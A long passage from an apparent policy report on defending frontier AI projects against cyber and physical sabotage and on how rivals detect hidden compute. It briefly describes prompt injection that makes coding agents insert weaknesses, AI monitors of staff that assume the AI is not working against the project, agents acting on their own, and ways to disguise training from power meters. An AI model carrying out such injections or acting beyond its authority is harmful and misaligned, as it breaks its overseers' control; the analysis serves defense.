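| Starting point | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 33 | Almost zero |
| Both searches ten times faster | 20 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 4% |
| Both searches and new flaws ten times faster | 200 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 33 | Almost zero |
| Only the attacker's search ten times faster | 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 83 | Almost zero |
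| Only the defender's search ten times faster | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Both searches ten times faster, a tenth as many new flaws | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 72% |

Equal progress on both sides helps the defender here, because a flaw the attacker discovers is useful only until it is fixed, and the fix is permanent. The attacker also can't know more flaws than exist. When f is 2 and b is 20, even an attacker who knew every flaw would have only ten to choose from.

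But the third case cancels the whole gain. AI writes code much faster than people do, and *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier, 2026) described the software AI was producing at the time as generally full of vulnerabilities. If a project uses AI to write ten times as much code of the same quality, it needs the tenfold improvement in repair just to stay where it was.

Running out of bugs completely is also a demanding goal. For a 95 percent chance that the attacker knows no flaw, H has to fall to about 0.05. If H starts at 33, both searches would need to become about 650 times faster, with no increase in new flaws. An attacker often needs to chain several flaws together, so the defender could succeed with a smaller speedup.

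The number of flaws the attacker knows at the start matters as much as the speedup. That number is about 56 if f matches Ablon and Bogart's 6.9-year lifetime, but about two if f matches Brown's one-year lifetime. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for the software inside a frontier project.

### Fixes that arrive late

The model treats a flaw as gone once the defender has written the fix. If the project installs 20 fixes a year, each 30 days late, the average number of known but open flaws is

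20 × 30 ÷ 365 = 1.6.

That is about half the 3.3 secret flaws in the second row of the table, but these flaws may be easier to exploit once their fixes are public. With 200 fixes a year, the number rises to 16. With 20 fixes a year, each installed within three days, it falls to 0.16.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), combines older data on how quickly people write patches, install them and develop exploits. In its model, the share of computers that attackers can exploit through a newly disclosed flaw peaks at 41 percent after 55 days and is still 8.5 percent after a year. Writing patches instantly would barely change this, since most patches already exist when the flaw becomes public. Installing them five times faster would help much more. The importance of fast installation favors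 a state-backed project, which can order updates to its own machines.

Fixing bugs can also fall behind finding them. This has happened in open-source software, and *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) warns that it could happen more widely. The model uses a single rate f for both finding and fixing, so a project that speeds up only its search gets little of the benefit shown in the table.

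Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, separate the two steps. Discovered flaws wait in a queue for repair, while the number of attackers using each flaw grows. In their starting case, the number of attackers grows at a net rate of 0.15, the defender discovers flaws at a rate of 0.25, and patching clears them at an effective rate of 0.20. A flaw then leads to 34 successful attacks on average before the patch. When AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55 and patching to 1.20, but discovery rises only to 0.50. The attackers now grow faster than the defender discovers flaws, and the average number of attacks becomes infinite. (Most flaws would still cause few attacks. The average is infinite because a few flaws go undiscovered for so long.)

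The attackers' growth more than triples because Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers attract others without changing the rate at which they finish and leave. The assumption that attackers attract others fits criminals who copy each other, but it fits a foreign intelligence service poorly, since the service would want as few people as possible to know about a flaw it has found. The warning about the slower step applies to both kinds of attacker. Cosandal and colleagues find that a fixed defensive budget is best split between discovery and patching so that discovery equals the patching capacity left over after keeping up with new flaws.

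### When more effort first helps the attacker

Political scientists use the term "offense-defense balance" for how much attackers and defenders must each invest to win. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes their result for cybersecurity as follows. Extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides are investing little, but Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it to help the defender when both are investing heavily.

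A new program shows how both can be true. Suppose it starts with 100 flaws, adds no more, and neither side has searched it yet. After a year, the number that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't fixed is 100(1 − e^(−a))e^(−f). Using the same starting rates as before:

| Speed of both searches | Flaws known to the attacker after a year |
|---|---|
| Starting rates | 7.8 |
| 4 times faster | 14.8 |
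| 10 times faster | 8.6 |
| 30 times faster | 0.2 |

Faster searching at first lets the attacker find flaws that nobody would otherwise have found that year. Once searching is fast enough, the defender fixes nearly all of them before the year ends. A project that wrote its software from scratch just before a race began could be near the worst point in this table, so it should search the code thoroughly before using it.

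*Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts a similar course for the world as a whole, with a rough 2026 and 2027 because users install patches slowly, and then an advantage for defenders. By contrast, the Center for a New American Security's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) expects that AI may disproportionately help attackers. It lists the growing cost of running the best models as one of the challenges. That would hurt a hospital much more than a frontier project, which owns the models and many chips.

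Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defense and nine that it favors offense, and concluded that there was no single answer to which side AI would help. The answer may be clearer for a single kind of target, so the table applies seven of the arguments to a frontier project.

| Argument | Favors | In a frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design the network | Defense | Strong, if the project builds new systems |
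| Defenders can use local computing power | Defense | Strong, since the project has the chips to run AI defenders |
| Defenders can watch their own network | Defense | Strong only if someone acts on the warnings |
| Attackers need only one success | Offense | Weaker where there are several layers of protection |
| Defenders must keep services running | Offense | Weaker than for a bank, since training can pause |
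| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Offense | Possibly worse under government control |
| Attackers choose when to strike | Offense | Strong, since a rival can wait for the decisive phase |

On these points, a frontier project looks better placed than most organizations. Its main disadvantage is how motivated its attackers are, which the balance leaves out.

### Whether the search runs dry

In the model, every flaw is equally easy to find. Lohn and Jackson use a more realistic rule in which searchers find the easy flaws first. After t weeks, the discovery rate is

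R = Ct^(−α),

where C is the rate in the first week and α measures how quickly the search dries up. If α is above 1, the total number of discoveries approaches a limit. If α is below 1, the searcher keeps finding flaws indefinitely, at least until the program really has none left.

Simple automated tools that feed a program random variations of an input have an α of 2 to 4. At an α of 2, the rate of finding flaws after ten weeks is a hundredth of the rate in the first week. For people competing for bug bounties, α is about 0.4, and Lohn and Jackson estimate a C of about 6. With those values, bounty hunters would still find about 1.2 flaws a week after a year, and one every two weeks after ten years.

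Lohn and Jackson conclude that a more creative searcher could even do harm, by constantly giving attackers new flaws that users are slow to patch. This risk is smaller for a project that patches quickly. Such a project would still have reason to run a creative search, because a rival will run one regardless.

It isn't clear yet which kind of searcher AI resembles. The best guess in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed, because severe flaws tend to be simple once someone looks. The essay makes exceptions for some memory errors, flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in the design of encryption. Firefox is some evidence against this guess, since Mozilla was still fixing over 200 flaws a month six months later. Some of those may have been new mistakes or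 minor flaws, but a project should not plan on only a quarter of its severe flaws remaining after one search.

The same essay points out that if both sides search the same code with the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which the defender can then fix. A rival with a stronger or different model would find more of the flaws the defender had missed. The project's lead in AI therefore helps protect it, but a rival that stole its best model would learn which flaws the project was likely to overlook.

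### Writing fewer flaws in the first place

In the model, halving the number of new flaws halves the number the attacker knows. The simplest way to introduce fewer flaws is to run less code and change it less often. That is difficult for research software, which engineers change constantly, but the programs that control access to the weights could be small and stable.

Another way is to rewrite programs in memory-safe languages. Older languages such as C let a program read or write the wrong part of the computer's memory, and an attacker can often use such an error to take control. Rust and similar languages prevent most of these errors automatically. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each estimated that memory errors cause about 70 percent of serious flaws in their products. Eliminating all memory errors would reduce b from 20 to 6 and the attacker's known flaws from 33 to 10.

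Rewriting large programs used to take years. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days. That speed doesn't show that the new version has fewer flaws. A translation can preserve the original's mistakes in logic, such as letting the wrong person approve a request, and Rust lets programmers bypass its memory-safety protections in parts of a program. But a project could now rewrite software that it would previously have had to keep patching.

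In formal verification, engineers write a precise description of what a program must do, called a specification, and then prove mathematically that the program follows it for every possible input. Testing can only show that the program worked on the inputs someone tried. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* describes an ideal case in which a perfect defender builds and runs a system with no vulnerabilities, so even a perfect attacker could not break in.

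The best-known example is seL4, a small program that runs at the center of an operating system and keeps other programs apart. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that they proved about 8,700 lines of C correct, which took about 20 person-years of work on the proof and its tools. At that rate, about 435 lines per person-year, a million lines would take around 2,300 person-years.

AI could remove much of this labor. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, with a proof that the program Lean checked (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Machine-checked proofs suit security work because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. If AI cut the labor of verification to a hundredth of what seL4 required, a million lines would take about 23 person-years, which a state could easily pay for.

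The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on generating secure code fifth in importance for AI security, and formal verification ninth. Their example of a property worth proving is that an AI cannot send data out without permission. Proving this is a much narrower task than proving a whole project secure, and more achievable.

### Making each flaw less useful

A defender can also make it harder to do damage with a flaw. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* looks at precautions that are too labor-intensive to use today, rather than at bug fixing. It focuses on insiders because most outside attackers first have to impersonate an insider.

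An AI could read every command an employee types, block the dangerous ones and refer doubtful ones to a colleague. It could carry out sensitive tasks itself, so that administrators could request changes in plain English without needing the power to make them. It could write the detailed permissions that limit each program's access to what it needs, a task so tedious that few people outside the military do it. And it could investigate every suspicious event, including the many that busy staff ignore.

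These measures could stop an attacker whose zero-day the defender never finds. A spy who would succeed on the hundredth attempt may get only one, because the project can catch and dismiss them after it. Redwood Research calls easy security plausible but says the argument is not an airtight case that Security Level 5 (SL5) will be trivial. The argument assumes that the AI is not working against the project. An employee might still trick the AI, but some of the measures could work anyway. For example, an AI investigating odd network traffic doesn't need to read anything the suspect wrote.

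Lohn adds that an AI attacker may need a lot of computing power to work well, which would be hard to hide inside a classified network. An attacker that relies on a model outside the network has to keep communicating with it, which an air gap prevents. In a frontier project, though, the attacker might be able to use the project's own chips.

### What bug fixing leaves open

Some flaws are in hardware, where software updates can't remove them. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in the design of many processors that let programs read memory they were not supposed to access. Software makers could work around it, but only new chips removed it. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, so a flaw like this can make even a fully verified program insecure.

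A few such flaws could matter more than all the others. In the earlier case where both searches are ten times faster, if one of the 20 new flaws each year is in equipment that the project replaces only every five years, the attacker knows about 4.2 flaws in that equipment and about 3.2 in the software the project can repair quickly. One-twentieth of the new flaws then make up more than half of the flaws the attacker can use.

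A program without bugs can still be set up badly, for example with a forgotten account that still has access to everything. AI may be good at finding such mistakes, but every network has its own, and staff can introduce new ones whenever they change something. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI agents that break into live networks will remain a serious problem long after software flaws have run out.

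Attackers can target the staff instead. Lohn and Jackson calculate the chance that at least one employee falls for a fraudulent message and nobody reports one. Sending more messages makes it more likely that someone falls for one, but also that someone reports one. With typical human-written messages, the attacker does best by sending 26, which succeeds 28 percent of the time. If AI writes messages as persuasive as a skilled human's personal approach, nine are enough for an 84 percent chance of success. A detector that catches a quarter of these messages brings the chance back down to 28 percent. The inputs are rough, and access to one employee's account falls far short of access to the weights, but fixing every flaw in the project's software would not change these figures.

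Suppliers could introduce the same weakness in many places. Lohn warns that if a few AI models write most of the world's software, their coding patterns and mistakes will spread to products that appear unrelated. Buying from two suppliers gives less protection if the same model wrote both products, although developers could tell the model to vary its code.

Verification is also limited because a proof covers only what the specification mentions. A proof that weights never leave an enclave without two approvals would not prevent two deceived employees from approving a transfer, or corrupted data from ruining a training run. Deciding what to prove is harder in security than in mathematics, where everyone can usually agree on the statement, because the defender has to guess what the attacker will try. Schneier expects attackers who run out of software flaws to look for loopholes, meaning things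 a system allows but its designers never intended.

### The repair system as a target

The AI that finds and fixes bugs gives attackers another way in. AI agents can mistake text they read for instructions, so an attacker can hide commands in a document or code, a technique called prompt injection. Lohn describes how an attacker might place such commands in a source of information that many programming agents use, so that the agents add weaknesses to the code they write. Schneier says it is unclear whether anyone will ever solve this problem.

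An agent that can change any program in the project would be an especially valuable target for attackers. It could also act on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The project could limit the danger by giving each agent access to only one program, having a different model check its changes, and requiring proofs where possible. It could also have people approve every change, but repairs could then go no faster than the reviewers, and the project would lose much of the speed that made running out of bugs seem possible.

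## Physical attacks on data centers and their supplies

An attacker who can't break into a project's software can still cut its power, block its supplies or bomb the building. The first known attacks of this kind on large commercial data centers came in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two AWS regions were still disrupted more than six months later.

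### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

AWS rents out computers in geographic regions. It splits each region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power so that a fire or blackout in one shouldn't affect the others. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) region has three zones.

Objects hit a data center in one zone of AWS's UAE region at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1 and started a fire, according to the company's status log (AWS, 2026). The fire department shut off the power, including the backup generators. The region's other two zones and its main storage service kept running.

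About 17 hours later, a second zone lost power. The storage service could survive the complete loss of one zone but not two, so it began to fail. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region. The website and command tools they used to manage their machines also malfunctioned when they needed to move their data out. The disruption eventually affected more than 100 services.

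AWS at first described a local power problem, then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed near one of its facilities in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and the power supply, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Estimated repair times in the UAE grew steadily longer.

| Date in 2026 | AWS's outlook for the UAE region |
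|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery several hours away |
| March 2 | At least a day |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in one zone unrecoverable, no date for the rest |

In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still listed the region's services as disrupted, although some customers' programs had kept running there throughout.

AWS's Bahrain region fared worse. Drone activity disrupted it again in late March, according to *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (Arab News, 2026). The loss of a second zone then took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). In September, AWS gave up on recovering any data stored only in Bahrain and promised its next update for early 2027.

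The March drones may not explain all of that loss, because Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain data hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The UAE zone hit on March 1 is better evidence of what a single strike can do, though the continuing war probably slowed repairs there too. Gladstone estimated that a $20,000 attack could disable a data center for six months. The six-month figure now looks more believable, but the strikes provide no evidence of what such an attack would cost.

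### Why the backups failed

Engineers usually plan for accidents, which rarely hit two separate buildings at once. Suppose each of three zones is out of action 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are out at the same moment is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003, or about 0.03 percent.

This calculation doesn't work for a deliberate attack, because an attacker who has hit one zone can then target another. Nearby zones are also exposed to the same war and rely on the same electricity grid and fire department.

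Copies kept farther away remained usable. The database company MongoDB runs many of its customers' databases on AWS. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) told customers at the start of the outage that databases spread over several regions might see little or no impact. By April, MongoDB had no recovery option for data held only in Bahrain. AWS said most UAE customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

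### How a training cluster differs from a cloud region

A training cluster mostly runs a few very large jobs that can pause, whereas a cloud region runs many unrelated programs for many customers who expect it to respond at any hour. The cluster's most valuable data, its checkpoints and code, would take up a tiny fraction of a region's storage, and the owner can keep copies in another part of the country. A frontier project should therefore be able to avoid the permanent data loss that Amazon's customers suffered.

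Lost computing power is a bigger problem. A bank can move its website to a few rented machines elsewhere, but a training run may need tens of thousands of similar chips with very fast connections between them. Few places have that many chips to spare. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) puts the available share of data center space at about 1 percent.

A rough formula links the damage to the delay. If progress is proportional to computing power, an attack that removes a share s of the project's computing power for D months sets it back by

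delay = s × D.

To reach Delaney's six-month threshold, an attacker would have to disable the whole project for six months, half of it for a year, or a quarter of it for two years. The real delay could be shorter, because the project would drop its least useful experiments first and might take over chips that were serving customers. It could be longer if the attack destroyed the only cluster big enough for the main training run.

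A data center's risk of attack also depends on its location. The Amazon sites were within reach of Iran's drones and close to American military bases. Cloud providers want to be near their users so that responses arrive quickly, but training depends much less on location, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out. A government could therefore keep its training at home, far from most hostile drones, though long-range missiles or saboteurs might still reach the site.

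### Power, cooling and imported parts

The largest AI data centers need gigawatts of electricity, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Transformers lower the high voltage of the incoming power to a level the equipment can use. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which the cooling system must remove. Without cooling, the chips must soon shut down or suffer damage. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline even if the chips are intact.

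Many of these systems belong to outside suppliers. The American Security Project reports that the biggest data centers use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, often from small utilities with few IT staff and old control software. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. In one case, they spent ten months inside a small town's electricity and water utility. A project could therefore lose power because of flaws in its supplier's software, even if it had fixed every flaw in its own.

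On-site power plants would reduce this dependence, and American developers are building them quickly. But the plants still need fuel and turbines, and turbines are in short supply.

A rival could also withhold parts without attacking anything. The American Security Project lists circuit boards, optical transceivers (which carry data between machines over fiber) and liquid cooling equipment among the components American companies buy from China. The most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan. Cutting off these supplies wouldn't stop the project from using chips it already had. But if it had planned to double its computing power in a year, a year without new chips would leave it with half of what it expected.

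### How long replacements take

The wait for parts often decides how long an outage lasts. The available figures measure different things, and some are only one person's estimate.

| What the owner needs | Likely wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A key component at a large AI data center | Six months to a year | The site security lead interviewed by Harris and Harris |
| A large power transformer | About two and a half years | Average for new orders in 2025, from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie |
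| A new high-capacity grid connection | Years in some parts of the United States | Brookings |
| Repair of a bombed cloud region | More than eight months, unfinished | AWS's UAE region |

These waits mostly apply to customers in a normal queue. A government could take a transformer from another buyer or move one from a less important site, but only if the voltage and size matched. It could do much less about a general shortage. By May 2026, an estimated 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 had stalled, which the American Security Project attributes mainly to a lack of power.

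If losing one transformer cut a project's computing power by a quarter and a new one took two and a half years to arrive, the formula would give a delay of 7.5 months. If the project had a suitable spare in a warehouse and took two months to install it, the delay would be about two weeks.

### Guards and air defense

Guards, fences and barriers help against thieves, protesters and hired saboteurs, but they can't stop a missile. Hendrycks and colleagues say that above-ground data centers cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. Brookings says that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defense are all expensive and may not reliably stop a sustained attack by swarms of low-cost drones.

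Numbers favor the attacker here. Suppose a defense shoots down 90 percent of drones and 20 arrive. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

Even if the defense stopped 99 percent of drones, the chance of at least one getting through would be 18 percent. One drone wouldn't necessarily do serious damage, and a large site has many buildings, so a defense that stops most of an attack can still save most of the chips. But the owner also has to defend the power lines and substations outside the fence.

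American Security Project estimates that the United States needs another $2 billion of cyber and physical defenses for AI data centers by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing. Its only source for the $2 billion is a guide to data center costs. The amount is probably far too low if it has to include air defense at many sites.

### Burying the data center

A deep underground site would survive drones and many missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would be impractical for a frontier project. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. They add that replacing the chips would be awkward and that a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

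They cite no source for either number and show no calculation. The cost also covers the whole project, including chips, so the cost of digging alone can't be worked out from it. Several hundred billion dollars is no longer an extraordinary sum for AI. Amazon alone committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

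The construction time is the stronger objection, if the estimate is roughly right. If an ordinary data center takes two years to build, an underground one would take six to ten. A project that waited for it would lose four to eight years to avoid an attack that might set it back by one. The owner could keep working above ground in the meantime, but would be exposed during the years when rivals had most reason to strike. Building underground makes sense mainly for a government that starts long before it expects a crisis.

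Even in a finished bunker, a gigawatt data center needs large cooling equipment and power connections, some of which have to reach the surface. An attacker who destroyed the exposed parts would stop the work, but the chips would survive, so the outage would last only until the operator replaced those parts.

A project could get part of the benefit of going underground cheaply by burying only its backups, a few spare transformers and enough computers to run its best model. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers after the strikes. A construction bid would be much better evidence of the cost than the 2025 estimates.

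### Keeping spare parts

Spare equipment looks like the best value for a project that expects a small attack. Transformers, pumps and generators cost little compared with the chips they serve, and buying spares early cuts the repair time from years to weeks or months. The owner has to store them away from the site, because a strike could otherwise destroy the spares along with the equipment they are meant to replace.

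Spare equipment helps less against repeated attacks. AWS had to wait for permission to restore power after the first fire, then consider the safety of its repair crews while the war went on. Bahrain suffered further disruption within weeks of the first strike. An owner who expects another missile may decide not to install the spare transformer.

Spare chips are also much harder to justify, because thousands of frontier chips in a warehouse lose value quickly and contribute nothing to research. Full duplication, which the American Security Project describes as the standard for a completely fault-tolerant data center, would roughly double the hardware cost. A project in a race would rather use the second set of chips, which is a reason to spread the work over several active sites instead of keeping spares.

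### Spreading training over several sites

With five equal sites, an attack that disabled one for a year would cost the project about 2.4 months:

0.2 × 12 = 2.4.

The attacker would need to disable three sites for a year to pass the six-month threshold. The sites would have to be far enough apart that one campaign couldn't easily reach them all, and each would have to keep working when the others failed. Amazon's UAE zones met neither condition.

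The difficulty is sending results between the sites after every training step. With a model of 2 trillion weights, the size in Meta's recent work, two sites would each have to send the other about 4 terabytes per step at two bytes per weight. This would take 32 seconds over a link that carries one terabit a second. If each step took 30 seconds of calculation, the transfers would more than double the length of the run. The link speed and calculation time are invented figures.

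One solution is to let each site train its own copy of the model and combine the copies only occasionally. Combining them every 100 steps would add only about 1 percent to the training time. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

Training across a few large sites already works for frontier models. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple data centers, according to its 2025 report on the model. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, to work on the same job. Meta's method of restarting only the affected copy of a model would also help a training run spread across sites survive the loss of one.

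Training on many small, scattered machines is much less advanced. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest runs over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier runs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of both AI races and MAIM, predicts that better algorithms, hardware and distributed training will eventually let developers surpass today's frontier without big data centers, but gives no date. Rivals with big data centers would benefit from the same improvements, so a project without them could still fall behind.

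Spreading out also creates security problems, because more sites mean more staff, suppliers and cables to protect. The draft SL5 standard forbids direct network links between its most sensitive enclaves, though a project more worried about missiles than spies might accept them.

### Physical and cyber attacks compared

The table assumes that the project has already hardened its software and kept good backups.

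| | Cyberattack | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Low, since the attacker needs an insider or a flaw nobody has found | High if the weapon gets through and the target is the right one |
| Deniability | Often good | Poor for missiles, better for small acts of sabotage |
| Duration | Usually hours to weeks, longer if nobody finds the cause | Months or years |
| Risk of escalation | Fairly low, since states hack each other all the time | High, especially if people die |

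Cyberattacks can also put hardware out of use. The Viasat attack used only software but forced customers to replace their modems. A cyberattack on a power or cooling system could damage equipment that takes months to replace, and would be harder to trace than a missile.

The Amazon strikes are good evidence on reliability and duration but poor evidence on escalation. Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, so it had little need for deniability. Its Revolutionary Guard openly claimed responsibility, saying that Amazon supported the American military. A government that attacked an AI project in peacetime would be escalating much more. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

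An attacker could also strike the wrong data center. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that risks nuclear war by firing a missile at a data center because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced model there. It might make this mistake because the rival has started hiding its work. Spreading training over several sites makes the mistake more likely, and it also forces an attacker who wants a long delay to plan a bigger attack from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. That would limit the harm from a mistake, though it could also make leaders more willing to order a strike.

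*Against racing to AGI* raises the same concern as Delaney, that hardening a project against sabotage could leave its rivals with missile strikes as their only way to stop it. Better software alone wouldn't have this effect, because a rival could still withhold parts, hack a power company or pay someone to damage a substation. Each of these would be less likely than a missile strike to start a war. To close off these options too, a project would need its own power, a stock of spare parts and suppliers outside its rival's control.

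## What rivals can see of a large AI project

Before a government can decide to sabotage a rival's AI project, it has to know where the computers are, what they are doing and how capable the resulting models are. Satellites can usually locate a large site. Learning the rest mostly takes spies or the owner's cooperation, and defenses against sabotage also keep out spies.

### Finding the buildings

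Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, researchers learn about sites from company announcements, news reports and earlier research, then study them with satellite images and building permits. They tell a data center from a warehouse by the cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation.

The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the computers use, since its size has to match the heat they give off. The researchers count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its type and size, and calculate

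power for computers = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implied about 212.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it applied its cooling tower model to a different kind of equipment. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of chips.

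To convert power into computing capacity, the researchers also need to know which chips are inside. They usually infer this from who owns the chips and when the site opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a site in Inner Mongolia, estimating that it has 170 megawatts for computers and Huawei chips equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. (Researchers often measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents".) With actual H100s, which need about 1.275 kilowatts each including the server, and 14 percent extra for other equipment, the same power would support

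170,000 ÷ (1.275 × 1.14) = about 117,000 chips.

A rival that guessed the wrong chip could therefore be off by almost half even if it had the power exactly right.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest may be missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, rather than because it is hidden. An intelligence agency has better satellites and secret sources, so it would presumably miss less.

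The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that public images are better for following construction than for discovering sites or watching them operate. In April 2025, the company building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so a rival that watches a large site from the start could have a year or more of warning.

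### How well a data center can hide

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data center a tenth that size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one a hundredth that size fits in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single image classifier, which recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

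It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Chip sales roughly limit how much computing power could be hidden. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips they count to specific companies, and they expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for.

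A state could also put a data center in an unusual place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers one on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Once running, it might be impossible to detect, but satellite images of the shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably reveal its construction. Large training runs also need frequent hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater. A site in a mine with its own power supply would be much easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the construction as mining.

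Another option is to split the chips among many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studies whether American power companies could find such sites. A group of sixteen H100s, with cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 homes. That load would stand out on its own meter, so Parshall assumes that each group shares the meter of a business using at least five times as much power. The United States has about 235,000 such places. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would need about 131 of them for two years.

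Suppose inspectors visit these businesses at random. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 131 groups, they must visit a share f of the businesses such that

1 − (1 − f)¹³¹ = 0.95, which gives f = 2.3 percent.

That is about 5,300 visits over two years. At that pace, the network would have an even chance of staying hidden for about six months. The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognize the chips when they visit the right building, that the meters are accurate and that nobody uses off-grid power.

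A similar search has worked in practice. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at an estimated 4,000 sites, each using about as much as one of these groups of chips. The power company compared readings from different points on its network and cut the theft by over 80 percent. A foreign rival would not have the company's access to the network, and a state hiding its own project would control both the meters and the inspectors.

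The two-year period also assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. Parshall calculates that at today's pace, a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Finishing a run of 10²⁷ calculations at a single site in that time, instead of two years, would take 107,000 H100s rather than about 20,000, and over 170 megawatts of power rather than 32. Without such a treaty, a state would therefore struggle to hide a leading project, though it could more easily hide a smaller one if it accepted falling behind.

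### What the computers are doing

A finished data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that satellites are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from others. Infrared images can help show whether a site is running, because a building in operation may stay at a nearly constant temperature all day, but not who is using it. Epoch AI often cannot find out which company rents a site.

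A power meter at the site could also reveal whether the chips are training a model. In each training step, the chips use more power while calculating than while combining their results. This cycle repeats about once a second, a steady rhythm that serving customers doesn't produce. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. From five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

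They also tried eight ways to disguise training. Only one worked, and it involved varying the amount of work enormously from step to step. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of runs. In small experiments, models trained this way needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to learn as much.

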